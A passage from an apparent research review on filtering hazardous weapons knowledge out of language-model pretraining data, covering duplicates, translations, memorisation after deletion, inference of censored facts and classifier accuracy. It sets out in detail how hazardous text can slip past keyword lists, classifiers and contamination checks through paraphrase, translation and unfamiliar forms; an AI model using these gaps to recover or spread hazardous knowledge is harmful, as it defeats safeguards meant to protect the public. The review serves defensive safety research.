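| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 | 55.1 | 48.8 |

On MuSR, semantic duplicates helped about as much as exact copies, while merely similar texts hardly helped. This suggests that the model gained from the content of the duplicates and not just from training on the same topic. But the most similar texts for MuSR had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4, so they may not have been very close to the mysteries. On MBPP, duplicates and similar texts differ by 6.3 points, but each figure has a standard error of about 3.4, so the gap is weak evidence. Semantic duplicates of ZebraLogic made little difference or did harm.

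The group also tested a more realistic proportion of duplicates. Since 40 per cent of the top 0.1 per cent of candidates were duplicates, they estimated that 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP question. To match that rate, they mixed four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR mysteries into a set of 10,000 ordinary examples. After ten passes, three models scored 13 to 17 points higher on those mysteries than versions trained on the ordinary examples alone. They also scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125 mysteries, which had no duplicates in the set. For Olmo 3, part of this second gain came from the comparison model getting worse, and there was no gain after five passes.

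The models improved on the other mysteries, which shows that they partly learned how to solve this kind of puzzle. That skill would not supply a particular quantity or temperature, which a model would have to get from text or work out. MMLU is a closer stand-in for technical knowledge because it tests many facts, and most of the evidence on translation uses it.

### Translated copies

Only 1 to 2 per cent of the Olmo 3 duplicates were in a different human language from the test question. In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested what models can learn from such copies. They trained two multilingual models on benchmark questions translated into seven languages, then tested them on the English originals. Scores rose in 35 of the 42 combinations of model, benchmark and language.

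All 14 MMLU scores improved after training on translated questions. The score of Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, rose from 63.8 per cent to between 65.3 per cent (after training on German) and 80.6 per cent (Spanish). Training on the English questions raised its score to 98 per cent. Gains were larger on MathQA, a set of mathematics problems in which much of the content is numbers. On the science questions of the ARC benchmark, half the scores fell, which Yao and colleagues attribute to poor translations. European languages generally helped more than Chinese, Japanese or Korean.

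The group also tested methods that detect contamination from a model's behaviour, which auditors use when they cannot see the training data. One method measures how much of a question's answer options the model can reproduce from memory. Llama 3 scored 73 per cent after training on the English MMLU questions and 10 per cent with no such training. After training on any of the translations, it scored below 5 per cent, so by this measure it appeared less contaminated than it did with no such training.

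Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, obtained similar results with Arabic. They fine-tuned four models on English material plus a varying share of the MMLU test questions in Arabic. English scores rose in all four models as that share increased, by 3 to 11 points. Some of the gain may come from extra training, because the runs with more Arabic also had more text in total. On XQuAD, which supplies a passage containing each answer, three models finished with higher scores and one with a much lower score.

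In all these experiments, researchers trained finished models on the test questions themselves. The results are good evidence that a model can use in English what it learned in another language, but they do not show how few translated pages it would take.

In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024), Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues searched web crawls from 2017 to 2020 and found translations of 9.4 per cent of unique English sentences and 17.5 per cent of French ones. Of the sentences with a translation, 57.1 per cent existed in at least three languages. But sentences that appeared in many languages tended to be short and simple. Most of those the group sampled and traced came from low-quality articles on subjects such as deciding to be happy. These articles were probably written to earn advertising revenue, and the sites that publish them are unlikely to translate much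 virology.

Developers who translate training data are less selective. For *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) machine-translated a random sample of 155 million high-quality English web documents into 36 languages, without selecting by topic. This turned about 100 billion English tokens into 4.8 trillion. Some languages have versions from two or three translation systems, so one English page can become as many as 57 texts. Models trained on this corpus scored about 15 per cent higher on standard benchmarks than models trained on as much text from a multilingual web corpus, so other developers have a reason to use it.

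If a filter misses a hazardous page in the English source, dozens of translated copies remain that English matching cannot find. If the developer filters before translating, the hazardous pages it deletes are never translated. After translation, the developer can still trace the copies, because Idahl and colleagues kept an identifier linking each one to its source. These links may be lost if people republish the translations on ordinary websites and a later crawl collects them.

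The group tested whether removing benchmark questions mattered, then released the translated corpus without removing them. An n-gram search of the English source had flagged 34,969 documents. A small model trained without those documents learned at about the same pace as one trained with them. Thinly scattered leaked questions may have little effect on average scores, but an average could easily hide that a model had learned a few individual facts.

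### Common exercises and rare facts

The main objection to applying the Olmo 3 results to weapons knowledge is that people often restate programming exercises, but few have any reason to restate an obscure laboratory detail. Every beginners' course needs a task like picking the even numbers out of a list, so teachers keep reinventing it.

The share of items with duplicates varies with the kind of material. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have duplicates than hard ones, and Spiesberger and colleagues found no duplicates of the MuSR mysteries. Yang and colleagues found rephrased versions of 8 to 19 per cent of the questions in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, in code datasets drawn from large pretraining corpora. In two instruction datasets, they found rephrased versions of only 0.5 per cent of MMLU questions. The finding that three-quarters of CodeForces problems have a duplicate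 therefore doesn't show that the same share of hazardous passages do.

The comparison has limits, though. MuSR's stories are artificial puzzles that nobody had much reason to retell, whereas scientists routinely restate published findings in abstracts, reviews and theses. The MMLU figure comes from instruction datasets, not web text, and the search of at least one of them considered only the closest match to each question. Matching also misses paraphrases in factual text outside programming. *DecomposeRL* reports such paraphrases among its fact-checking claims, some of which are biomedical, but gives no count.

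Machine rewriting weakens the objection further. People mostly restate what is useful or popular, but a program that translates or paraphrases a whole corpus also restates its obscure pages. Spiesberger and colleagues point out that developers now often rephrase training text on purpose, and that Olmo 3's pretraining data contains relatively little rephrased text. Corpora with more synthetic text may have more duplicates of rare material.

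Rare facts may have few copies, but matching can still miss them. If it catches 6 per cent of reworded copies, about the best result for CodeForces, a fact with a single reworded copy would stay in the data 94 per cent of the time.

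## Retraining experiments on what models learn from fragments

The most direct way to find out what a model learns from the text a filter leaves behind is to delete every match, retrain the model from scratch and test it. Training is expensive, so these experiments mostly use small models. Most test whether a model can reproduce particular wording, because that is easier to check than whether it has learned the content.

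### Text that models completed after its removal

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained four models of 304 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded when it produced the next 25 exactly. The smallest model did this for 76,648 documents and the largest for 175,813. They then deleted these 50-token sequences from the corpus, retrained each model from scratch and repeated the test.

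The retraining experiments compared four deletion rules. The mildest removed only exact copies of the sequences. The other three removed any 50-token stretch of the corpus that shared a run of 20, 10 or 5 tokens with one of those sequences. The ranges in the table cover the four model sizes.

| What the rule deleted | Share of corpus deleted | Sequences still completed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 0.05% | 40 to 48% |
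| Anything sharing 20 tokens | 0.6% | 8 to 10% |
| Anything sharing 10 tokens | 1.6% | 2.5 to 4% |
| Anything sharing 5 tokens | 31% | 1 to 1.8% |

Most of what survived the deletion of exact copies was boilerplate. A random sample includes citations of study guides, pages on the history of surnames and transcripts of slide shows that repeat their own titles. The web has thousands of such pages that differ only in a name or a date, so a model can learn the template from the others. But the sample also includes real content, such as the standard definition of dyslexia. A passage from the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution also survived, because the corpus still contained a copy that left out a few words and split "wherein" in two, so exact matching missed it. Liu and colleagues searched for close variants of a few randomly chosen survivors and found some for each.

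Most of the texts that survived the strictest rule were patterns that a model can continue without having seen the text, such as the alphabet, the ten times table or a repeated heading. The group found no case in which a model did more than continue a pattern or reconstruct a text from similar ones.

The strictest rule deleted every passage that shared five consecutive tokens with a list of US presidents and their terms of office. Given the start of the list, with the entries for George Washington and John Adams, a retrained model still correctly continued with Thomas Jefferson (1801–1809) and James Madison (1809–1817). This result is harder to dismiss as the model simply following a pattern. The model had presumably learned the dates from pages that gave them in another form, such as "Jefferson was president from 1801 until 1809".

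The 5-token rule, the strictest, is also extremely wasteful. It deleted about 10 billion tokens to suppress sequences that together contain fewer than 9 million. That was 19 times as much text as the 10-token rule deleted, yet for the model with 1.6 billion parameters it lowered the share of completed sequences only from 2.6 to 1.1 per cent. The 10-token rule provided most of the benefit and removed under 2 per cent of the corpus, a loss that a developer with a list of hazardous passages could probably accept.

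However, this experiment can't show whether the models still learned the content. A model that learned the definition of dyslexia but worded it differently would count as failing to complete it. The results also depend on the choice of sequences. They all came from the openings of web pages, where titles and templates are common, and the original models had memorised every one, which usually happens to text with many copies. A rare technical passage would have fewer variants left in the corpus.

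In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the exact-copy test on a larger scale. They retrained OLMo-2, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 210 billion tokens, after replacing all training text that contained any of 1,000 memorised sequences. The new model still completed 74.4 per cent of the sequences. This figure may be higher than in the original experiment because many of the memorised texts were software licences or boilerplate from a genealogy website. Bordt and Pawelczyk did not test stricter rules for replacing text.

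Researchers usually treat retraining without the unwanted data as the ideal that unlearning methods should imitate with less compute. Liu and colleagues point out that if a retrained model can still produce a deleted passage, an unlearned model that perfectly imitates it could too.

### Altered copies that add up

The group also tried to teach models a text without showing them a matching run of tokens. They took three recent texts of about 250 tokens, including a news article and a blog post, and created up to 2,000 corrupted versions of each. In one method, they replaced about half of the tokens at random, choosing different ones each time. After fine-tuning on these versions, even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could reproduce the original word for word. Another method cut the text into overlapping pieces and surrounded each piece with random tokens. Models mostly failed to learn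 the text from pieces of 25 tokens, and only some succeeded with pieces of 100. Larger models generally did better.

So these models could correct noise in damaged copies of a whole text much more easily than join separate pieces of it. This is mildly reassuring about scattered fragments, although all the corrupted versions were artificial.

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, measured how much lightly altered copies contribute to memorization. They generated 100 artificial passages of 100 tokens each, inserted ten copies of each into a book, and fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion parameters on the books. They then compared how well the model predicted these passages and 100 similar ones that were not in its training data. Their detection score is the probability that this test rates a randomly chosen training passage as more likely to have been in the training data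 than a randomly chosen new one. A score of 0.5 means no detectable memorization, and 1 means perfect detection.

| Copies of each passage in the training set | Detection score |
|---|---|
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |
| One exact copy and nine with 4 tokens replaced | 0.87 |
| One exact copy and nine with 32 tokens replaced | 0.68 |
| One exact copy | 0.59 |

Nine copies with four changed tokens were almost as effective as nine exact copies. Copies with nearly a third of their tokens changed still helped.

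Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye extended the test to four models with about 1 to 3 billion parameters in *The mosaic memory of large language models* (2026). A copy with 10 per cent of its tokens replaced was worth 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy, and one with half replaced was worth 0.13 to 0.19. For one model, they also cut a passage into pieces of 20 tokens and scattered these through the training data. A full set of pieces was worth 0.48 of an exact copy. Fragments had more effect here than in Liu and colleagues' experiments, probably because a model needs much less memory of a passage to find it slightly familiar than to recite it.

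Paraphrases by three language models contributed 0.13 to 0.34 times as much to memorization as exact copies, and those that kept more of the original phrases contributed more. Copies with 15 per cent of their tokens replaced at random contributed 0.43 times as much, even though the replacements often made the passage nonsensical. The group concludes that this kind of memorization depends mainly on shared wording and only a little on shared meaning.

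The detection score measures how familiar one exact passage is, so it can't establish that matching methods, which also work on shared wording, would catch the copies that matter most. When Spiesberger and colleagues used the murder mysteries in the Olmo 3 audit to measure whether models could answer questions, reworded mysteries helped almost as much as exact copies. A paraphrase may teach a model a lot about a passage's content even if it teaches little about the wording.

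Shilov and colleagues also looked for altered copies in SlimPajama, a corpus of 627 billion tokens whose developers had already removed near-duplicate documents. They chose 100 sequences that each occurred about 1,000 times. On average, each had about 4,000 further copies that differed by at most 14 edits. Deleting everything that shared a 50-token run with the sequence would still have left about 2,500 altered copies within 20 edits of it. Their examples include Wikipedia articles about French villages, which all follow one template. Ordinary passages will have far fewer variants, because the group chose heavily repeated sequences.

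### Email addresses that disappeared

Removing similar text from the training data does stop models from reproducing some strings. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model on Wikipedia passages containing real email addresses, each inserted once. The model did not output some of the addresses soon after training on them, but did so later, after training on other text. The group suspected that similar names in the later text had caused this.

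To test this, they took 177 of these addresses, deleted every later text that contained the names in them, and repeated that stage of the training. All but 10 of the addresses stopped appearing, although the addresses themselves were still in the earlier training data.

Chance may explain part of this drop. In a separate test with four addresses, the group replaced the later text with a new selection, and the addresses appeared in only 36 per cent of trials. This suggests that many addresses would have disappeared after almost any change to the data. Still, 10 out of 177 is about 6 per cent, far below 36 per cent, so the matching names probably mattered.

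When Borkar and colleagues deleted all the addresses that a model had reproduced and fine-tuned the model again, it reproduced others that had not appeared before. They had to do this four times before the same 25,000 prompts produced no more addresses. The new ones were already close to being memorised, judging by how well the original model predicted them. A developer therefore cannot assume that a model that passed a test before a deletion will still pass it afterwards.

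### From strings to facts

It makes sense that email addresses are relatively easy to remove. Someone's name gives a rough idea of their address, but not whether it has a dot, an initial or a number in it. A model can learn those details only from text that contains all or most of the address. A random eight-digit number is an even clearer case, since deleting every copy leaves the model with a one in 100 million chance of guessing it.

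Arbitrary strings are also hard to learn. Stanford AI Lab's *What is verbatim memorization?* reports that models need a fair number of repetitions to memorise a sequence word for word, and that sequences with shuffled tokens are harder to memorise than ordinary ones.

The half-hour rest in the earlier pancake recipe is a different sort of detail because it has a purpose, which is to give the starch time to swell. Someone who knows this and knows how long other batters rest can make a good guess without ever reading a pancake recipe. If general knowledge narrows the choice to no rest, half an hour, two hours or overnight, even a random pick will be right a quarter of the time. To remove a fact like this completely, a developer would also have to delete the reasons for it, which are usually part of the knowledge the model is supposed to keep.

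GPT-2 learned basic French from fragments alone. English pages that quote a French saying often translate it too, and common French words recur across many such pages, so the model sees many small, consistent examples. Deleting any one page would make no difference, which is an argument for filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents, as Rathi and Radford do. French is a rather loose analogy for weapons knowledge, though. Everyday French words are much more common than specialist laboratory details, and rough French is useful in a way that a rough version of a technical procedure may not be.

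### Inferring a fact that no document states

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can piece together a fact from scattered evidence. Their stated interest was what happens when a developer censors dangerous knowledge but leaves hints in the training data.

In their best-known experiment, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements about real places given made-up names. One statement was that "City 50337" is 16,900 kilometres from Sydney. A single distance places the city on a large circle around Sydney, but distances from several known cities narrow it down to one point, in this case Paris. No statement named Paris, and all the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away.

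The group did this for five cities, with about 5,000 statements for each, and fine-tuned ten versions of the model. When asked what a city was really called, the models gave the right name 56 per cent of the time on average. The models could also use what they had inferred. In a multiple-choice question about local food, where the wrong answers were dishes from neighbouring countries, they gave the right dish a probability of 57 per cent. The prompts contained none of the distances, and the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

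The models seem to have worked out the cities during training rather than while answering. An ordinary GPT-3.5 essentially failed to identify the cities when the group put up to 200 of the training examples in its prompt, again without letting it write out its reasoning.

Results on four other tasks were mixed:

- **Functions.** The models saw single inputs and outputs of 19 unnamed arithmetic functions. They could write down most of the simple ones, including additions of large numbers in a follow-up test (x + 883, for example), but struggled with more complex formulas.
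- **Coins.** The models saw individual flips of biased coins. Telling a 70 per cent chance of heads from an 80 per cent chance with reasonable confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models' direct answers were often wrong, but the probabilities they gave to each option pointed the right way in 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5 and all eight of GPT-4.
- **Hidden variables.** The models saw whether sums of several unknown zeros and ones were odd or even. GPT-3.5 gave the correct values a probability of 80 per cent on average.
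- **Mixed functions.** The models saw examples from two functions without any names to tell them apart. They identified the pair more often than chance would predict, but performed poorly overall.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks on which the group compared them.

The city experiment was easier than recovering a censored fact for two reasons. First, the training data contained thousands of statements about the same label in nearly the same form, whereas hints about a real laboratory detail would be few and scattered under varying names among billions of irrelevant documents. Second, GPT-3.5 had already been trained on information about Paris, so it had to connect a new label to a city it could describe. A model trained on filtered data would have to infer something it had never seen. The addition task is closer to that, since nothing in the model's earlier training tied the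 number 883 to the function's name. But in that task, subtracting the input from the output in any single example gives the number.

Treutlein and colleagues judged that the models of 2024 were unlikely to do this in situations that matter for safety, which would require much more complex inference. They also noted that the variety of real pretraining data could make such inference either harder or easier.

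Later studies have mostly found models inferring broad traits. According to *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), models fine-tuned to pick the riskier of two options could describe themselves as risk-takers. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes a model that learned to answer with bird names from the 19th century and then behaved more generally as if it were living in that century. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), after GPT-4o learned descriptions of fictitious chatbots, it could name at least one of them from sample answers.

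A trait like caution or an old-fashioned style affects every example in a training set, so each one is further evidence of it, whereas a specific temperature or quantity might affect only a handful. These studies are therefore better evidence of unexpected generalisation than of models' ability to restore a particular missing number.

### Can a capable model work out what is missing?

The more general worry is that more capable models will reconstruct missing knowledge by reasoning. A filter has to leave most of biology and chemistry in the corpus for the model to be useful to scientists, and many specialist facts follow from general principles combined with facts that are harmless on their own. Treutlein and colleagues give the example of hints in descriptions of standard laboratory protocols. A model that reasons better can infer more of these specialist facts, so the same filter should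 become less effective with each new generation of models.

The usual reply is that practical work depends on details that nobody can derive. People find out by trial and error which of several plausible methods works, since theory often can't predict it. Some of what they learn is tacit, meaning they know it from experience but do not or cannot put it into words. A cook can tell by the look of the batter that it needs more milk, but would struggle to explain how.

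This reply is sound but incomplete. Tacit knowledge is a poor argument for filtering, because a filter cannot remove what nobody has written down. Filtering can help only with written details that a model could not work out for itself, such as the recorded results of long trial and error.

Reasoning can be useful without supplying every detail. Suppose a recipe involves ten choices, each with three plausible options, which makes 59,049 combinations, too many to try. If general scientific knowledge settles seven of the choices, only 27 combinations remain, and a patient cook could test them all. In a field where each trial is slow, expensive or dangerous, even 27 might be too many.

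The experimental evidence on reconstruction is thin. Liu and colleagues found no sign that their models had reconstructed a deleted text by reasoning, but the largest model had only 2.8 billion parameters and they tested only recitation. GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 suggests that the ability grows with capability. Spiesberger and colleagues' finding that practice on some murder mysteries made models better at others also suggests this, although those models improved a skill rather than recovered a fact. Failures from 2024 are weak evidence about today's models, which are far more capable and can reason at length in writing before they answer.

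A proper test would be to train a strong model on a filtered corpus, give it plenty of time to reason, and see which of the missing facts it could recover. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained are too small to settle the question.

In 2025, some companies' tests could not rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices with biological weapons. This is some indirect evidence that a lack of practical, tacit knowledge is not a firm barrier, because a firm barrier should have made such help easier to rule out. But failing to rule it out does not show that the models can provide it. The tests also measure everything a model can do, without separating what it remembers from what it works out, and filtering can affect only what it remembers.

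## Accuracy tests of keyword lists and classifiers

Keyword lists and classifiers flag documents by topic, so they can catch a hazardous page that shares no wording with any known text. Researchers test them by counting their errors on documents that are already labeled. The scores depend heavily on where those documents came from. For weapons-related topics, most of the test documents were scientific papers or text written by language models, whereas the filters have to work on web pages.

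### A filter built from expert-chosen papers

O'Brien and colleagues started with 24,453 biology papers that the makers of the WMDP benchmark had collected, including the papers its questions were based on. "Hazardous" here refers to the proxy knowledge in these papers. The group set some papers aside for testing and gave 15,231 to the language model Llama 3.3 to extract scientific terms that rarely occur in ordinary writing. The model then judged whether each term, on its own, was relevant to biological risks. Finally, the group compared the papers with others on general biology and kept only terms with at least 40 per cent of their occurrences in the hazardous papers. This left a blocklist of 6,178 terms.

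The blocklist flags any document that contains two or more of these terms. This is a simple text search that takes little compute and runs on ordinary processors. It flagged 8.4 per cent of the 410 million documents in the pretraining corpus, or about 35 million. The strict version of the filter deletes all of them. In the milder version, a classifier scores the flagged documents and deletes only those above a threshold.

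The classifier is a fine-tuned version of ModernBERT-Large, a fairly small model for analysing text. Nearly all the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, and O'Brien and colleagues worried that a classifier trained on them would miss the same knowledge in other forms, so they had a language model rewrite each hazardous paper as a lecture, an exam and an article. They didn't split versions of the same paper between the training and test data, so the classifier was never tested on a rewrite of a paper it had trained on. They also added about 75,000 web pages labelled by Llama 3.3, which was instructed to mark borderline cases as hazardous. In all, the classifier trained on 198,184 documents, about a third of them hazardous.

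The group set a very low threshold of 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. The classifier scored long documents in chunks, and a document was removed entirely if any chunk scored above the threshold. This removed about 5 per cent of documents from the data for the last stage of training, which contained more science than the main corpus. A threshold of 0.5 removed 2 per cent. Building and running the whole pipeline added less than 1 per cent to the computation needed for training.

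### What the blocklist's 98 per cent recall measures

In a test on papers and their rewrites, the blocklist had a recall of 98 per cent and a precision of 58 per cent. Given the make-up of the test set, this means it flagged about half of the harmless documents, many of which were general biology papers. Adding web pages to the test left recall at 98 per cent but lowered precision to 44 per cent.

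However, the blocklist had already flagged all of these web pages. The test therefore could not include a hazardous web page that the blocklist had missed, and every harmless web page in it counted as a false alarm. The 98 per cent figure measures recall on scientific papers and machine-written versions of them, and the blocklist's recall on web pages is unknown.

Labelling enough documents to measure either filter's accuracy on the real corpus would have been too much work, so O'Brien and colleagues instead looked at random samples of what the milder filter had deleted. The samples included biomedical papers, but also a news report on oil prices during the Omicron wave, an encyclopedia entry on a basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19, and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering. They concluded that their filters probably have high false-positive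 rates and that better engineering could lower them.

A sample of deleted documents cannot show what a filter missed. Models trained on the filtered data scored much closer to chance on WMDP's biology questions, which O'Brien and colleagues take as indirect evidence that the filters caught enough of the relevant text.

### A small miss rate in a large corpus

Nobody knows how many documents in a web corpus are hazardous. If the share were 0.1 per cent, a corpus of 410 million documents would contain 410,000 hazardous ones, and a filter with 98 per cent recall would miss about 8,000. The blocklist flags 35 million documents, so its precision would be about 1.2 per cent, far below the 44 or 58 per cent in the tests, where more than a third of the documents were hazardous.

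Adding a classifier as a second step raises precision but can only lower recall, because it can clear flagged documents but cannot flag new ones. If the classifier recognised 95 per cent of the hazardous documents that the blocklist flagged, the combined recall would be 93 per cent, and about 28,000 hazardous documents would remain.

Recall is hard to measure directly because missed documents are so rare. The 8,000 misses would be scattered among 375 million documents that the blocklist did not flag, a rate of about one in 46,000. A reviewer would have to read that many pages, on average, to find one. A language model could do the reading, but if it wrongly flagged one harmless page in 1,000, it would raise 46 false alarms for every real miss.

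### Familiar and unfamiliar forms

A filter's recall is likely to be higher on known examples than on the web, because the test examples resemble those used to build it. O'Brien and colleagues' test papers came from the same collection as the papers that supplied the blocklist terms. Rewriting papers as lectures and articles adds less variety than it seems to, because the instructions told the model to keep all technical terminology and numerical data. A blocklist will usually catch a lecture that keeps the original paper's vocabulary.

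People often explain technical matters without technical words. A blocklist drawn from professional cookbooks might contain "crêpe", "batter" and "griddle", but a letter to a grandchild could give the whole recipe with phrases like "the mix" and "in the hot pan". A research paper may use dozens of specialist terms, but a forum post that answers one question might use only one, so a filter that requires two would miss it.

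A modest number of unfamiliar documents can account for most of a filter's misses. Suppose nine-tenths of the 410,000 hazardous documents are in familiar forms, and the filter catches 98 per cent of these but only 50 per cent of the rest. It then misses about 7,400 familiar documents and 20,500 unfamiliar ones. Overall recall is 93 per cent, but a test on familiar examples alone would measure 98 per cent.

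One easy check would be to train the classifier without any exams and then count how many of the exam versions it catches. This would give some idea of how well it works on a form it wasn't trained on, but only for forms that someone has thought of.

### Anthropic's comparison of methods

Chen and colleagues compared several ways of finding text about CBRN weapons. The method that needed the least computation scored each document by how densely it used names from a list of those that warrant caution. They also tested FastText, a simple classifier that weighs single words and pairs of neighbouring words. The holdout-loss method uses two language models, one of which was given extra hazardous text through fine-tuning or in its prompt. It flags a document if that model predicts the text much better than the other does. They also fine-tuned a small language model on labelled examples, and asked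 the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet to flag text that fit a written definition of harmful content.

The group had no labelled documents, so it generated some. For the harmless set, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered chemistry and biology questions from the general exam MMLU. For the harmful set, a version of the same model trained to be helpful without refusing answered WMDP questions. The prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest F1 score (which combines precision and recall), at 0.96, and the small fine-tuned model came second with 0.94. The group left the list of names out of this comparison because it covers only some kinds of harm.

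Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a whole pretraining corpus would have cost too much, so the group scanned the corpus with the small model and tried the prompted classifier as a second step. The second step made the filter worse, and models trained on the resulting data scored slightly higher on hazardous questions than models trained on unfiltered data. Adding the list of names to the small model did not consistently improve results, perhaps because the small model already caught most of the same documents.

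Chen and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic ones in the test. Each synthetic document answered a single exam question, and the two sets of questions covered different subjects, so a classifier could do well by recognising the subject. A web page may mention a dangerous agent in a history lesson or include one useful detail in a long article on something else. They also suggest that their idea of harm was too nuanced to put into a prompt, but that the fine-tuned model could learn it from examples.

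Neither explanation fully accounts for the result. A second step that cleared too many documents would leave the filter with little effect, but it should not make a model score higher on weapons knowledge than one trained without a filter. Chance may have contributed, since the unfiltered model scored only about nine percentage points above random guessing. Either way, a difference of 0.02 in F1 on synthetic documents did not predict which filter would work better.

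### Single words or whole documents

Rathi and Radford built two classifiers for medical text, one for whole documents and one for individual tokens. A token-level filter can hide the words about *E. coli* in an article on growing vegetables and keep the rest. Token labels are hard to obtain because nobody has marked millions of words as medical or not.

Rathi and Radford derived the labels from the internal activity of Gemma 2, an open language model with 9 billion parameters. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. After identifying 600 medical features, they labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features responded unusually strongly. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with weaker responses, so that it covers all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".

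Running this procedure on the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so they used the labels to train a classifier that needs much less. It combines two small language models, one reading forwards and one backwards, because the words on both sides show whether "virus" refers to a disease or to computers. On web text, it had an F1 score of 0.894, compared with 0.812 for a classifier based on ModernBERT-Large. The document-level classifier used the same pair of small models but learned from labels by Claude Sonnet 4, and its F1 score was 0.941.

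In Rathi and Radford's training experiments, the token-level filter removed as much medical ability as the document-level filter and reduced biology ability less, even though its classifier scored lower. The two scores are not directly comparable because the tasks and reference labels differ. The document-level classifier makes one decision per page, often an easy one, whereas the token-level classifier has to find where the medical part of a sentence starts and stops. Rathi and Radford also describe the token labels as noisy, and even a perfect classifier would lose points wherever those labels are wrong.

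Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used the same definition of medical text but tested their document classifier on randomly sampled web pages. It had an F1 score of only 0.78, even though it ranked a random medical page above a random non-medical one 98 per cent of the time. Their classifier was simpler than Rathi and Radford's, which may explain part of the gap. F1 also falls when the unwanted text is rare. A classifier that catches 90 per cent of unwanted pages and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others has an F1 score of 0.92 if half the pages are unwanted, 0.63 if one in 20 is, and 0.03 if one in 1,000 is.

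The table lists the F1 scores with the material and labels behind them.

| Classifier | Test material | Source of labels | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist (O'Brien and colleagues) | Papers and rewrites | Experts who collected the papers | 0.73 |
| Same blocklist | Papers, rewrites and flagged web pages | Experts and Llama 3.3 | 0.61 |
| Prompted model (Chen and colleagues) | Model-written answers | Exam that supplied the question | 0.96 |
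| Fine-tuned small model (Chen and colleagues) | Model-written answers | Exam that supplied the question | 0.94 |
| Token classifier (Rathi and Radford) | Words on web pages | Features of Gemma 2 | 0.894 |
| Document classifier (Rathi and Radford) | Web pages | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.941 |
| Document classifier (Glarou and Jaggi) | Random web pages | The language model Qwen3 | 0.78 |

None of these scores comes from human labels on ordinary web pages. Glarou and Jaggi did check Qwen3's labels against 300 pages they had labelled by hand, and Qwen3 scored 0.89, so some of their classifier's apparent errors are probably errors in Qwen3's labels.

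At a strict threshold, Glarou and Jaggi's classifier had a precision of 94 per cent but a recall of only 51 per cent. They used that threshold to select medical text for another purpose, where false positives would have been harmful. For the filter itself, they deleted the highest-scoring documents, which made up a fifth of the corpus. They warn that their web test data may lack the same kinds of medical text that the filter misses, because they used the same classifier to identify the medical test pages.

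Good labels may be scarcer for weapons than for medicine, so it matters how well a classifier works when trained on poor ones. Rathi and Radford trained strong classifiers on labels from deliberately weak ones. The strong classifier was more accurate than the weak one at the token level but less accurate at the document level. They also found that a token-level classifier did nearly as well when each token was given the label of its sentence or document. An expert without time to label individual words could therefore still supply useful training data by labeling whole pages.

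### Text about a topic and text that teaches it

All these classifiers detect text about a subject, but the developer wants to remove the text from which a model learns a dangerous ability. Rathi and Radford point out that some text improves an ability without containing any obvious knowledge of the field, like the lesson on starch in the pancake example.

An alternative is to trace a model's answers back to the training text that improved them. *Bergson* (2026), a paper on software for this, describes a test with one of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 130 million tokens, mostly from the hazardous WMDP papers, and estimated how much each token had helped with the benchmark's biology questions. When they repeated the training without the most helpful 10 per cent of tokens, the model's loss on the questions rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003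 when they removed a random 10 per cent.

This is good evidence that the estimates identify influential tokens. But the test compared the method with random deletion, so it does not show that the method beats a topic classifier. It also began with a small set of mostly hazardous papers, whereas a filter has to find such papers among hundreds of billions of tokens.

### Other languages

O'Brien and colleagues, Rathi and Radford, and Glarou and Jaggi filtered only English corpora. No published study appears to have measured how much hazardous text these filters, or similar ones, miss in other languages.

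O'Brien and colleagues found that their classifier had mistakenly deleted exercises in translating English into French, such as a sentence about drought monitoring. They suspect that it made such mistakes because it was trained only on English. If so, its scores on French text are unreliable, but a few false alarms do not show how often it would miss a hazardous French page.

The blocklist might work partly in some other languages, because Latin species names and many gene abbreviations look the same in a French or Spanish paper as in English. Most ordinary technical terms differ between languages, and a paper in Russian or Chinese would contain few strings that match an English list. A developer could translate the list or train a multilingual classifier, but would need labelled hazardous documents in each language to test either one.

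Multilingual filters exist for other purposes. *Apertus* (2025), a paper on an open multilingual model, describes toxicity classifiers for nine languages, including Chinese and Polish. Its developers removed the highest-scoring 5 per cent of documents in each language. A fixed share is easy to apply, but it removes the same proportion of text however much unwanted material a language has.

Results for one language may not carry over to another. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) describes filters that select well-written pages. When trained on one broader set of examples, the Arabic filter seemed to do worse than no filtering, while classifiers trained on several languages together worked best for Spanish and Chinese. Selecting well-written text is very different from detecting hazardous text, so these results are only a reason to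 test hazard filters separately in each language.

### Scans, code and tables

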